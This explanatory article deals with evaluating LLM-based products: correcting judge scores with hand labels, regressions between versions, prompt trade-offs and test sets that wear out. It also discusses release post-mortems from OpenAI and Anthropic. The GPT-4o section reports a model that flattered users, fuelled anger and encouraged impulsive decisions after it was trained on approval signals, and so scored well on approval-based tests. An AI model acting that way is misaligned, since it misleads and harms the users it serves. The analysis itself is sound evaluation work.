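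estimate = share acceptable among the labelled replies + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other replies − judge's pass rate on the labelled replies)

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. If the hand-labelled items are a random sample, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has the same form, with a weight of 1 / (q0 + q1 − 1), which is 1.67 for this judge.

The formula has an intuitive reading. The judge passed 78% of the labelled replies but only 75% of the others, which hints that the 200 labelled replies happen to be slightly better than average. The methods differ in how far they lower the estimate in response to that three-point hint:

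| Method | Weight | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 80% | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | 0.50 | 78.5% | ±4.6 points |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 77% | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 75% | ±8.4 points |

The best weight depends on how informative the judge's verdicts are. In the labelled set, 92% of the replies the judge passed were acceptable, compared with 36% of those it failed. Multiplying the difference, 0.56, by 0.9, the share of replies without labels, gives a best weight of 0.50. Plain PPI beats the labels alone only when the best weight is above 0.5, which is why the two are level here.

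In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that for large samples with randomly chosen labels, plain PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that for pass-or-fail verdicts, no method of this general kind can be more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. In simulations with 2,000 outputs, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of plain PPI. With a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

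When a judge scores on a scale, a single weight can't capture uneven gaps between its scores. For example, its 4 and 5 may mean almost the same thing to a human reader, while its 2 and 3 are far apart. Chen and colleagues found that PPI++ remained valid in such cases but was less precise than a method that estimated the average human score for each judge score separately.

### How many labels is a judge worth?

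The gain is easier to picture as an *effective sample size*, the number of labels that would give the same precision without a judge. For *n* labels among *N* judged outputs, Arawjo gives this formula:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. For the team's judge, ρ² is 0.336, so 200 labels are worth 200 / (1 − 0.336 × 0.9), or about 287. If the judge scored an unlimited number of replies, they would be worth only 200 / (1 − 0.336), or about 301. Enlarging the log from 2,000 replies to 200,000 would therefore hardly help.

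The judge saves the team 87 labels, or almost three hours of reading at two minutes a reply. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4, where the labels are as informative as about 1.5 times as many without a judge. At a ρ² of 0.6, this rises to about 2.3 times as many. Arawjo considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use. For pass-or-fail verdicts, ρ² values of 0.4 and 0.2 correspond to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.6 and 0.43.

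The team's judge falls just short of 0.4. Its verdicts cost a few dollars at most, so three hours of reading still looks like a good return for them, but this leaves out the work of building the judge. If the team uses 60 of its 200 labels to tune the judge's prompt, the remaining 140 are worth about 204 labels with the judge's help. For a single evaluation, the team would have done nearly as well by reading 200 replies without building a judge. Building one is worthwhile if the team can use it again on later versions.

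A judge can agree with people most of the time and still not reduce the number of hand labels needed. If 90% of replies are acceptable and a judge passes 90% of all replies at random, it agrees with the reader on 82% of them, and its pass rate is right on average. But its verdicts have zero correlation with the reader's, so adding them to 200 hand labels gives an estimate no more precise than the labels alone.

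### The limit on savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a cleverer formula can't save many more labels if the labels are a random sample, the verdicts are pass or fail, and the method is unbiased and uses only the verdicts. Under those conditions, the labels can never be worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) times their number, and PPI++ with the best weight is already optimal.

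Their main result is that a judge no better than the system it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it scores. This limit applies when the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system produces acceptable outputs, because ρ² then can't exceed 0.5.

A typical judge from Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback meets this condition, because it would be right 91% of the time, while 92.5% of the feedback was valid. Its ρ² is only about 0.06, so combining its scores with 200 hand labels would give an estimate at most as precise as one from 212 hand labels alone.

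The complaint team's judge isn't subject to this limit because it agrees with the reader on 86% of replies, while only 80% of the replies are acceptable. The judge therefore makes 0.7 times as many mistakes as the system (14% against 20%). Dorner and colleagues extend their result to such cases, and the limit here is 2 / 0.7, or about 2.9 times. The team's gain of about one and a half times is well below that.

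Comparing the two error rates is most meaningful when judging an output is about as hard as producing it, as with multiple-choice questions, where a judge has to know the answer. Checking whether a customer service reply mentions the postage is probably easier than writing a good reply, so judges could save more hand-labelling on criteria like this one. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge this exception.

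In their experiments with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the largest possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses, it never reached two. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the gain somewhat on MMLU, to slightly above two for one more model, Llama 3 70B. Today's judges are stronger, but so are the systems they evaluate, and the proof depends only on how the two compare.

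### When labels are very scarce

PPI++ estimates the best weight from the labelled set, and the estimate can be badly wrong when the set is tiny. The weight depends on how much the share of acceptable replies differs between those the judge passed and those it failed. If a team labels 20 replies and the judge failed only one of them, the share among failed replies is either 0% or 100%, so that one reply's label determines whether the weight is large or close to zero.

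*Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) studied this problem using over 50,000 answers from several language models, each labelled by hand as a refusal or not. Eyre and Madras repeatedly drew small labelled samples and 1,000 unlabelled answers, and estimated how often the models refused. PPI++ usually gave more accurate estimates than the labels alone. For some models it reduced the error by about 30%, but for others it increased the error by up to 20%.

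They suspect that PPI++ does badly when the judge gives nearly everything the same verdict. The formula for the weight divides by the variance of the judge's verdicts, so when that variance is small, a slight error in the numerator becomes a large error in the weight. To fix this, they add a small constant to the denominator, which pulls the weight towards zero. In the case where PPI++ did 20% worse than the labels alone, this version did 10% better. It helped most at around 20 labels, and with larger sets it gave much the same results as ordinary PPI++.

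The theory that PPI++ is never worse than the labels alone holds only for large samples, so it gives no guarantee to a team with few labels. PPI++ seems to have done worse than the labels alone in Chen and colleagues' test on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They labelled 10% of between 414 and 494 comparisons, or about 41 to 49 each time, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. Chen and colleagues don't report intervals for the labels alone, but the textbook formula gives widths of about 23 to 26 points, so the judges may have added nothing. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the judge was only slightly better than chance at predicting the votes.

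Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each version, and his evalstats software reports no corrected statistics for fewer than 15. The software also moves the weight towards a safer value when there are few labels. The complaint team has enough labels to avoid the worst of this problem, but a team with 20 should compare the corrected estimate with the plain average of its labels before relying on it.

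### Correcting a comparison between versions

The correction matters most when the judge's errors differ between versions. Take the judge whose specificity drops from 0.7 on version A to 0.5 on B's longer replies, so that it passes 78% of both. The team has 200 labels in all, so it labels both versions' replies to the same 100 complaints and applies PPI++ to the differences. If B is truly worse on 15% of complaints and better on 5%, and the judge's errors on the two replies are unrelated, the team can expect these results:

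| Method | Average estimate of the change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 complaints | 0 points | ±2.4 points |
| Labels alone, 100 complaints | −10 points | ±8.5 points |
| PPI++ | −10 points | ±7.9 points |

The judge alone gives a precise but wrong estimate. PPI++ gives the right answer on average, but almost all of its precision comes from the labels. Adding the judge's scores to the 100 labelled complaints makes the estimate about as precise as 116 labels alone would, and raises the chance of detecting the regression by only a few percentage points.

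The judge helps less with this comparison than with version A's own score. The reader gives the two replies different verdicts on 20% of complaints and the judge does so on 30%, but much of the judge's variation is error. The squared correlation between the reader's and the judge's differences is 0.14, below Arawjo's minimum of 0.2. If the judge tends to make the same mistake on both replies to a complaint, those mistakes cancel and the judge will be more useful.

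The correction can work better with a better judge. In Arawjo's simulated example, the judge's preference for length hid a true improvement of 1.5 points. Correcting its scores with the 15 hand-scored items per version gave an estimate of +1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. This is a single artificial dataset, so it doesn't show how well the method usually works.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a test on a working search product with three versions, the existing one and two candidates. Experts produced 100 labels in two hours, and an LLM judge gave 8,400 verdicts. The judge scored all three versions too high, so its scores alone couldn't separate them. The corrected scores ranked one candidate first, the other second and the existing version last.

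The company then ran an A/B test, which shows different versions to different customers at the same time. The test confirmed the ranking, and the winning version raised daily sales by 4.07% and clicks by 5.71%. This is good evidence that the corrected score measured something that mattered to customers. But it is one case, and with three versions a random guess would pick the best one a third of the time. Divekar also doesn't say how the versions would have ranked on the 100 labels alone, so it is unclear how much the judge's 8,400 verdicts contributed. The labels were about the relevance of search results, which is a narrower question than whether a reply to a complaint is acceptable.

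In Divekar's results on a public set of shopping searches, combining 30 hand labels with verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points. Reaching that precision with hand labels alone would take about 48 of them. The verdicts on 60,000 searches cost $946, but 3,000 searches would have given nearly the same precision. The effective sample size formula predicts this, because 30 labels are already only 1% of 3,000 searches.

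### Labels from a different version

Labelling is slow, so a team may want to label version A's replies once and use those labels to correct the scores of every later version. Whether this works depends on what has changed, and the Rogan–Gladen formula has an advantage here.

Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled set and the new outputs, while PPI assumes that the average difference between human and judge scores is the same. That difference depends on the share of outputs that are acceptable, because the judge makes different errors on good and bad ones. If quality falls, the difference changes even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

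Suppose the team corrects B's scores with its 200 labels from version A. B's true rate is 70%.

| | Judge's pass rate | Rogan–Gladen | Plain PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge errors on B | 72% | 70% | 74% | 77% |
| Judge misses more of B's faults | 78% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the first row, only Rogan–Gladen gives the true rate. PPI++ does worst because it relies most on the old labels, which describe a better version. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where half of the new outputs were acceptable and the acceptable share of the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed.

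Lee and colleagues use this to argue for Rogan–Gladen, whereas Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ for its precision and leave systematic differences between the labelled and machine-scored sets to future work. They are answering different questions. If the labels are a random sample of the outputs being scored, the sets do not differ systematically and PPI++ is the better choice. If a team can only use old labels, Rogan–Gladen is safer, provided the judge still makes each kind of error at the same rate.

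The second row of the table shows what happens when that condition fails. The judge misses more faults in B's longer replies, so every method gives 80% and none detects the regression. A new prompt often changes the length and tone of replies, both of which affect judges, so old labels are least reliable after a prompt change, when the team most needs them. Dorner and colleagues similarly conclude that, without further assumptions, the judge's bias can vary so much between models that the evaluator has to estimate it again for each new one.

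The same problem arises if the mail changes, even if the prompt stays the same. A courier strike could fill the log with complaints about late parcels, on which the judge may be more or less accurate than on broken kettles. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an alternative method that can allow for different judge error rates in different groups of outputs, but the team would have trouble estimating those rates. If a tenth of the mail is about kettles, its 200 labels include about 20 kettle replies, of which perhaps four are unacceptable, far too few to estimate specificity.

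The simplest solution is to label some of B's replies. The team can still use its old labels to check whether a new judge is better than the current one.

### What the corrections depend on

PPI's guarantee holds only if the replies to be labelled are chosen at random. Suppose complaints with two requests make up a tenth of the log, and the judge passes 90% of the replies to them although only 60% are acceptable. If the reader finds these complaints interesting and they fill half of the labelled set, PPI will correct for a judge that is far too generous overall, and its estimate for version A will be about 66% instead of 80%. Labelling only the replies that the judge failed would be just as harmful, because the team would never see the faults the judge missed.

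A random sample doesn't have to give every reply the same chance of being selected. A team can label more of the replies that the judge failed, since those are more likely to be unacceptable, if it fixes the chances in advance and weights each label by one divided by its chance of selection. To compare two versions on the same complaints, it also has to label both replies to each complaint it selects. Arawjo found that some paired tests were less affected by small departures from random selection than other tests, but still advises teams to report any departure.

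The team also can't correct the scores with labels it used to tune the judge. The judge makes fewer mistakes on those replies than on the rest, so the correction would be too small and the margin of error too narrow. At the extreme, if the judge agrees with all 30 labels, PPI treats it as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each version's labelled set, a bad reply that the judge passes and a good reply that it fails. The two errors cancel on average but widen the margin of error.

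Finally, all these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. If the reader notices only half of A's unacceptable replies, she will accept 90% of A's replies, and even a perfectly executed correction will move the judge's score towards 90% instead of the true 80%. More labels from the same reader would make the estimate more precise without removing this error.

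The same happens if the criteria are wrong. If they don't cover whether the reply offers the remedy the customer asked for, the reader will pass a reply that politely offers a refund when the customer wanted her kettle repaired. A judge that fails this reply will then count as too strict, and the correction will raise version B's score.

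## How do teams test a change before release, and what still gets through?

The complaint team can use its judge to score 2,000 replies from each version, then correct the scores with hand labels. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but there is evidence for most of its steps.

1. Write down the criteria, the decision rule and the types of complaint to examine separately, before anyone sees a result.
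2. Run both versions on the same 2,000 complaints, with the settings the product will use. Run version A a second time to see how much changes by chance.
3. Apply the code checks, such as comparing each refund amount with the order record.
4. Have the judge score every reply.
5. List the complaints on which the judge's verdict changed between A and B.
6. Draw random complaints from both the changed and the unchanged ones, remove the version names, shuffle the replies and have a person label them.
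7. Correct the judge's comparison with these labels and apply the rule.
8. Release the new version to a small share of customers, watch what happens, and add confirmed failures to the test set.

Take the awkward case in which B writes longer replies and the judge misses more of their faults, so that it passes 78% of both versions' replies. If its mistakes on the two replies to a complaint are unrelated, its verdict still changes on about 600 complaints, half in each direction. The team has time to label both replies to 100 complaints, and might get these results:

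| Judge's verdicts | Complaints | Labelled | B really worse | B really better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed A, failed B | 300 | 25 | 11 | 0 |
| Failed A, passed B | 300 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Same for both | 1,400 | 60 | 6 | 1 |

The sample contains too many changed verdicts to represent the log, so the team weights each group by its size:

change = (300 × −11/25 + 300 × 2/15 + 1,400 × −5/60) / 2,000 = −0.104

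B is about 10 points worse, with a 95% interval from 3 to 18 points, although the judge's averages were identical. Reading the first group is also an efficient way to find out why, because 11 of its 25 complaints (44%) contain a real regression, compared with 15% of all complaints. But about half of B's regressions are in the third group, mostly because the judge passed both replies, so a team that reads only the changed verdicts will miss them.

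The number of verdicts that change between A and B is hard to interpret without a second run of A. If A's reply to one complaint in five is acceptable only half the time, about 530 of this judge's verdicts would differ between two runs of A. A team that had run A only once would find 600 changes between A and B alarming, even though two runs of A differ almost as much.

The team might decide in advance to reject B if the whole interval lies below zero, or if a single reply discloses another customer's details. Otherwise it releases B only if the interval rules out a fall of more than ten points. With 100 labelled complaints, a stricter limit of five points would block a version exactly as good as A about three times in four. The team sets the rule before seeing the results because a developer who has spent a week on B can easily find a reason to excuse a bad one.

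### Flips that an average hides

A *negative flip* is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new version doesn't. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in pass rate depends only on the difference between the two counts, so 300 negative flips and 300 positive flips leave the pass rate the same.

Even when a new model is better overall, it often gets some questions wrong that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of small open models on questions with known answers in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 gave the benchmark's answer, the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen 3, chose the howler monkey.

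The researchers wanted to predict which answers an update would break, using measures such as the models' confidence and how much their probabilities had changed. No measure worked best in every case. The old model's low confidence predicted broken answers fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but often little better than chance on programming problems. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model, which clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they discuss, by 1.8 points. Most of these measures need access to a model's internals, which a developer who rents a model doesn't have, so the complaint team has to run both versions and compare their answers.

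Some answers flip between right and wrong by chance. To separate chance flips from real changes, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times on each model. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 overall, but it did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. In law, the losses outnumbered the gains.

Cacioli also checked what a single run at temperature zero would have shown for two versions of Llama. The single run missed 179 of 425 reliable changes (42%), and 83 of the 329 changes it showed (25%) were not reliable. The paper's abstract describes the 25% as a share of unchanged questions, which would be many more than 83 questions.

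These studies used questions with an answer key. *MUSCLE* (2024) found many negative flips in dialogue summaries too, and more when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. But it scored the summaries with ROUGE, so a harmless change of wording could count as a negative flip.

Developers ran into this problem early because providers changed models without asking them. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested four prompts for detecting toxic comments on five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023, treating every pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 59% of the combinations of prompt and update, and 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Even when accuracy rose, at least one correct prediction almost always became wrong.

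The best prompt also changed. A detailed instruction had worked best for general web comments on four models, but on the newest it scored 8.7 points lower than a short instruction with two examples. A team that compares two prompts on one model can't assume the better one will still be better after an update.

Ma and colleagues argue that developers should test groups of similar inputs, which they call slices. An ordinary software test fails as soon as one result changes, so with a tenth of predictions breaking, it would fail at every update. An overall average can hide a decline concentrated in one group. In the paper's set of discussions from the programming site GitHub, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the set. The complaint team could define a slice as all complaints about kettles or all requests for repairs, and limit how far each slice's pass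 rate may fall.

### A prompt that helps one task and harms another

A new prompt can cause the same kind of hidden trade-off as a new model. In *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested this in January 2026 on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The original prompts were short and task-specific, and the "improved" version added a general system prompt with common advice, such as outputting only what the user requested and citing sources in brackets. Commey scored the outputs with code checks, and a case passed only if it met every check.

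| Task | Cases | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data in a fixed format | 20 | 100% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Answering from given sources | 15 | 93.3% → 80% | 93.3% → 86.7% |
| Following instructions | 15 | 53.3% → 66.7% | 46.7% → 53.3% |

Qwen 2.5 passed 41 of the 50 cases with either prompt, so a team that checked only the total would have missed that the new prompt made the model better at following instructions and worse at answering from sources.

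However, every change in the table comes from one or two cases, so each could easily be due to chance. Commey repeated each case five times and got identical results, but the models ran at temperature zero on one computer. The repeats show that the results were stable for these 50 cases, but we can't tell from them how other cases would turn out.

A further experiment added parts of the new prompt separately. A sentence telling the model to follow instructions did not change the scores. Adding the general rules to the user's prompt was enough to lower Llama 3's extraction score to 90%. Only the full system prompt lowered the scores on answers from sources.

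A later version of the paper used 30 cases per task and reversed the result on extraction. With Llama 3, the original prompt passed 0 of 30 cases and the improved prompt passed 28. With Qwen 2.5, the original passed 4 and the improved prompt passed all 30. The result probably reversed because the check was stricter. The first check could pick the data out of surrounding text, but the later one failed any reply that contained anything besides the data. Whether the prompt was an improvement depended on what the product needed, which the developer had to decide before running the test.

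The evidence of harm to answers based on sources held up better. Llama 3 fell from 19 passes to 16, and Qwen 2.5 from 26 to 16. When the general rules were in the user's prompt, Qwen 2.5 passed only 9, a drop too large to attribute to chance. These checks looked for citation marks and expected words, so the lower scores don't prove that the answers were less accurate.

### Test sets wear out

A test set gradually stops revealing new faults if developers keep tuning prompts on it, because tuning inflates the product's score on that set, just as it inflates a judge's. If a developer tries 20 new wordings on the same 100 complaints, each slightly worse than version A (a true score of 77% against 80%) and with unrelated errors, the best will score about 85% by chance. The developer will then release a wording that is worse than version A, believing it to be better.

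Reading the failures speeds this up. A developer who sees that a reply ignored a late parcel may add "always mention late parcels" to the prompt, and the case is then a poor test of how B handles other second requests.

A team can keep two test sets with different expected pass rates. One holds old failures that now pass, so the team can notice when one comes back. Anthropic says in its guide to evaluation that a regression set like this should have a pass rate of nearly 100%, and a fall from 100% to 95% is easy to see. The other holds complaints that the product still handles badly, which the team needs to measure whether a new version is better than the old one. The advice in Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals* suits this second set. They warn that a team that passes 100% of its tests is probably not challenging the product enough, and suggest that 70% may be more meaningful.

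Anthropic warns that a test set that has become too easy can hide a model's improvements. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by the model Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests didn't capture its gains on longer, more complex tasks. The company then built a new test from harder ones.

As with the judge's labels, a final check needs complaints that nobody has used for tuning. New mail is a good source, since complaints that arrive after a prompt is written can't have influenced it.

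### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o is the best-known case in which people's impressions conflicted with the scores. OpenAI describes the release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It rolled out the model on 24 and 25 April 2025. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI calls all of this behaviour *sycophancy*.

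The update had gone through four kinds of test:

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and high-stakes questions such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |
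| Expert testers using the model | Whether it felt helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's rules | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' unease. By Sunday, OpenAI saw from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

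OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training, and it believes this made the model more agreeable. The A/B test then used thumbs as one of its measures. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice is good, and adding more users to the test wouldn't have fixed this.

The company also believes that the problem was caused by a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. A team that tests a new prompt and a new retrieval system separately should therefore also test them together.

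In a comment on *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) says the biggest mistake was that OpenAI trusted automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. OpenAI agrees that this was the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release even when the metrics look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned an optional early-access phase for some updates and said it would announce even subtle updates.

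The case is weaker evidence for vibe checks than it first appears. The hands-on testers didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers were uneasy, how many bad replies they had seen, or how much unease would have stopped a release. It also doesn't say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well.

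An invented example shows why that last figure matters so much. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. Then only 23% of the updates that make them uneasy are bad, and a rule to stop whenever testers feel uneasy would mostly block good releases. The real percentages may be much more favourable to the testers, but nobody has published them.

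Testers' unease is still a good reason to look further. Within days, the team could have analyzed the replies that bothered them, written a criterion for the problem, and measured how often it occurred in a few hundred conversations from the old and new models.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, got worse in the spring of 2026 even though the company had automated tests and staff who used the product every day. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about it to three separate changes.

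| Change | Released | Tests before release | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | 4 March | Slightly lower quality on most tasks, much shorter waits | 7 April |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | 26 March | Passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 April | No regressions in several weeks of testing | 20 April |

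Anthropic's evaluations detected a small loss of quality from the first change. The company accepted the loss in exchange for speed but misjudged how much users would mind. They told it that they preferred the better answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) overlooks this when it says that the internal tests caught none of the three problems.

The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made the software delete reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later tested automated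 review on the faulty code, with enough surrounding context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 didn't.

The third change added a prompt instruction to use at most 25 words between actions and, unless the task needed more, at most 100 in final answers. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

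A drop that small is hard to detect. If it was three percentage points, with the new prompt doing worse on 8% of tasks and better on 5%, a team would need to run both prompts on the same 1,100 or so tasks to detect it with 80% power. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its tests, so it is unclear whether the first set was too small or covered the wrong tasks.

User reports prompted the investigation, particularly those with specific examples that engineers could reproduce. But the causes were slow to emerge because each change affected different users at different times. Together, the complaints looked like a vague general decline, which Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the faults. InfoQ reports that one outsider, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session logs and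 found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away.

Anthropic has since asked more of its staff to use the exact version customers get. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and examines the effect of individual lines. Changes that could lower quality will also go through a longer trial period and a gradual release.

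Several of these precautions suit a much smaller team. For example, the complaint team tests single complaints, so it would miss a fault that appears only when a customer writes back two days later. Some of its test inputs should be whole conversations with realistic gaps between messages.

Neither company's account shows how often its tests work. Companies publish a post-mortem when a bad release reaches customers, but rarely when a test stops one. OpenAI's offline evaluations may have blocked ten worse models before April 2025, or none. The two cases show some ways each method can fail, but not whether reading or automated scoring fails more often.

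### Can live monitoring replace testing before release?

In both cases, users found problems that the companies' tests had missed, which is one argument for releasing quickly and letting customers do the testing. PromptLayer, which sells tools for managing prompts, recommends making rapid changes based on what users actually do and building systems that handle unexpected model behavior gracefully. It has a commercial interest in this view, but the argument has some force because tests based on past complaints can't include events that haven't happened yet, such as a courier strike next month.

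The strongest test of a change is an A/B test, which splits customers at random between versions and measures what they do. The random split removes most other explanations for a difference. Anthropic notes that an A/B test can take days or weeks to reach a clear result and needs enough traffic.

At a small company, the test may take months rather than weeks. Suppose 10% of customers write back after an acceptable reply and 30% after an unacceptable one. If 80% of A's replies and 70% of B's are acceptable, 14% of A's customers and 16% of B's will write back. The ten-point difference in quality produces only a two-point difference in how many customers write back, because most customers who get a bad reply stay silent and some who get a good one write anyway. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 5,000 customers per version. At 100 complaints a day, the test would last 100 days,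 and B would give an unacceptable reply to about 500 more customers than A would have.

Monitoring without a comparison group has further gaps. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. Customers also can't report errors they don't notice. For example, if the system wrongly tells a customer that the refund period has ended, the customer may believe it. Users may also like a reply that is bad for them, as the GPT-4o test showed.

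These gaps matter more when an error can do more harm. If the worst outcome is a reply that apologises too often, the team can read 20 or 30 replies, release B to 5% of customers and switch back if complaints rise. A fault this minor doesn't justify ten hours of labelling. This approach works only if the fault is visible, a bad reply does little lasting harm, and the team can restore version A quickly.

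A small release limits the number of people harmed, but it delays the discovery of rare faults, so it doesn't work as a test for replies that disclose another customer's address. If the new version, B, does this once in 1,000 replies, running it on the 2,000 logged complaints has an 86% chance of producing at least one example. A code check that compares addresses with the order record can then find the fault before any customer is affected. If B instead answered five live complaints a day, the first example would take 200 days on average to appear, and a customer would discover it.

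Live use is most valuable as a source of new tests. In *Turning Fails into Features*, Wilinski and Balocco (2025) describe how the automation company Zapier turns feedback on its agents into repeatable tests. They warn that narrow tests can mislead a team choosing a model, and they leave the final decision to real users. In *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) describe a system at the video-editing company Descript that replays real users' projects whenever the model changes. It returns figures on quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours, and Descript uses signs of user dissatisfaction to guide the system's further development.

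The complaint team could do this on a smaller scale. When a customer writes back angrily, someone reads the exchange, decides whether the reply was faulty, and adds the complaint to the regression set with a few similar ones. Each month the team replaces part of its random sample with new mail. Otherwise the test set would gradually fill with complaints from customers who protested the reply, and it would miss the faults that customers silently accept.
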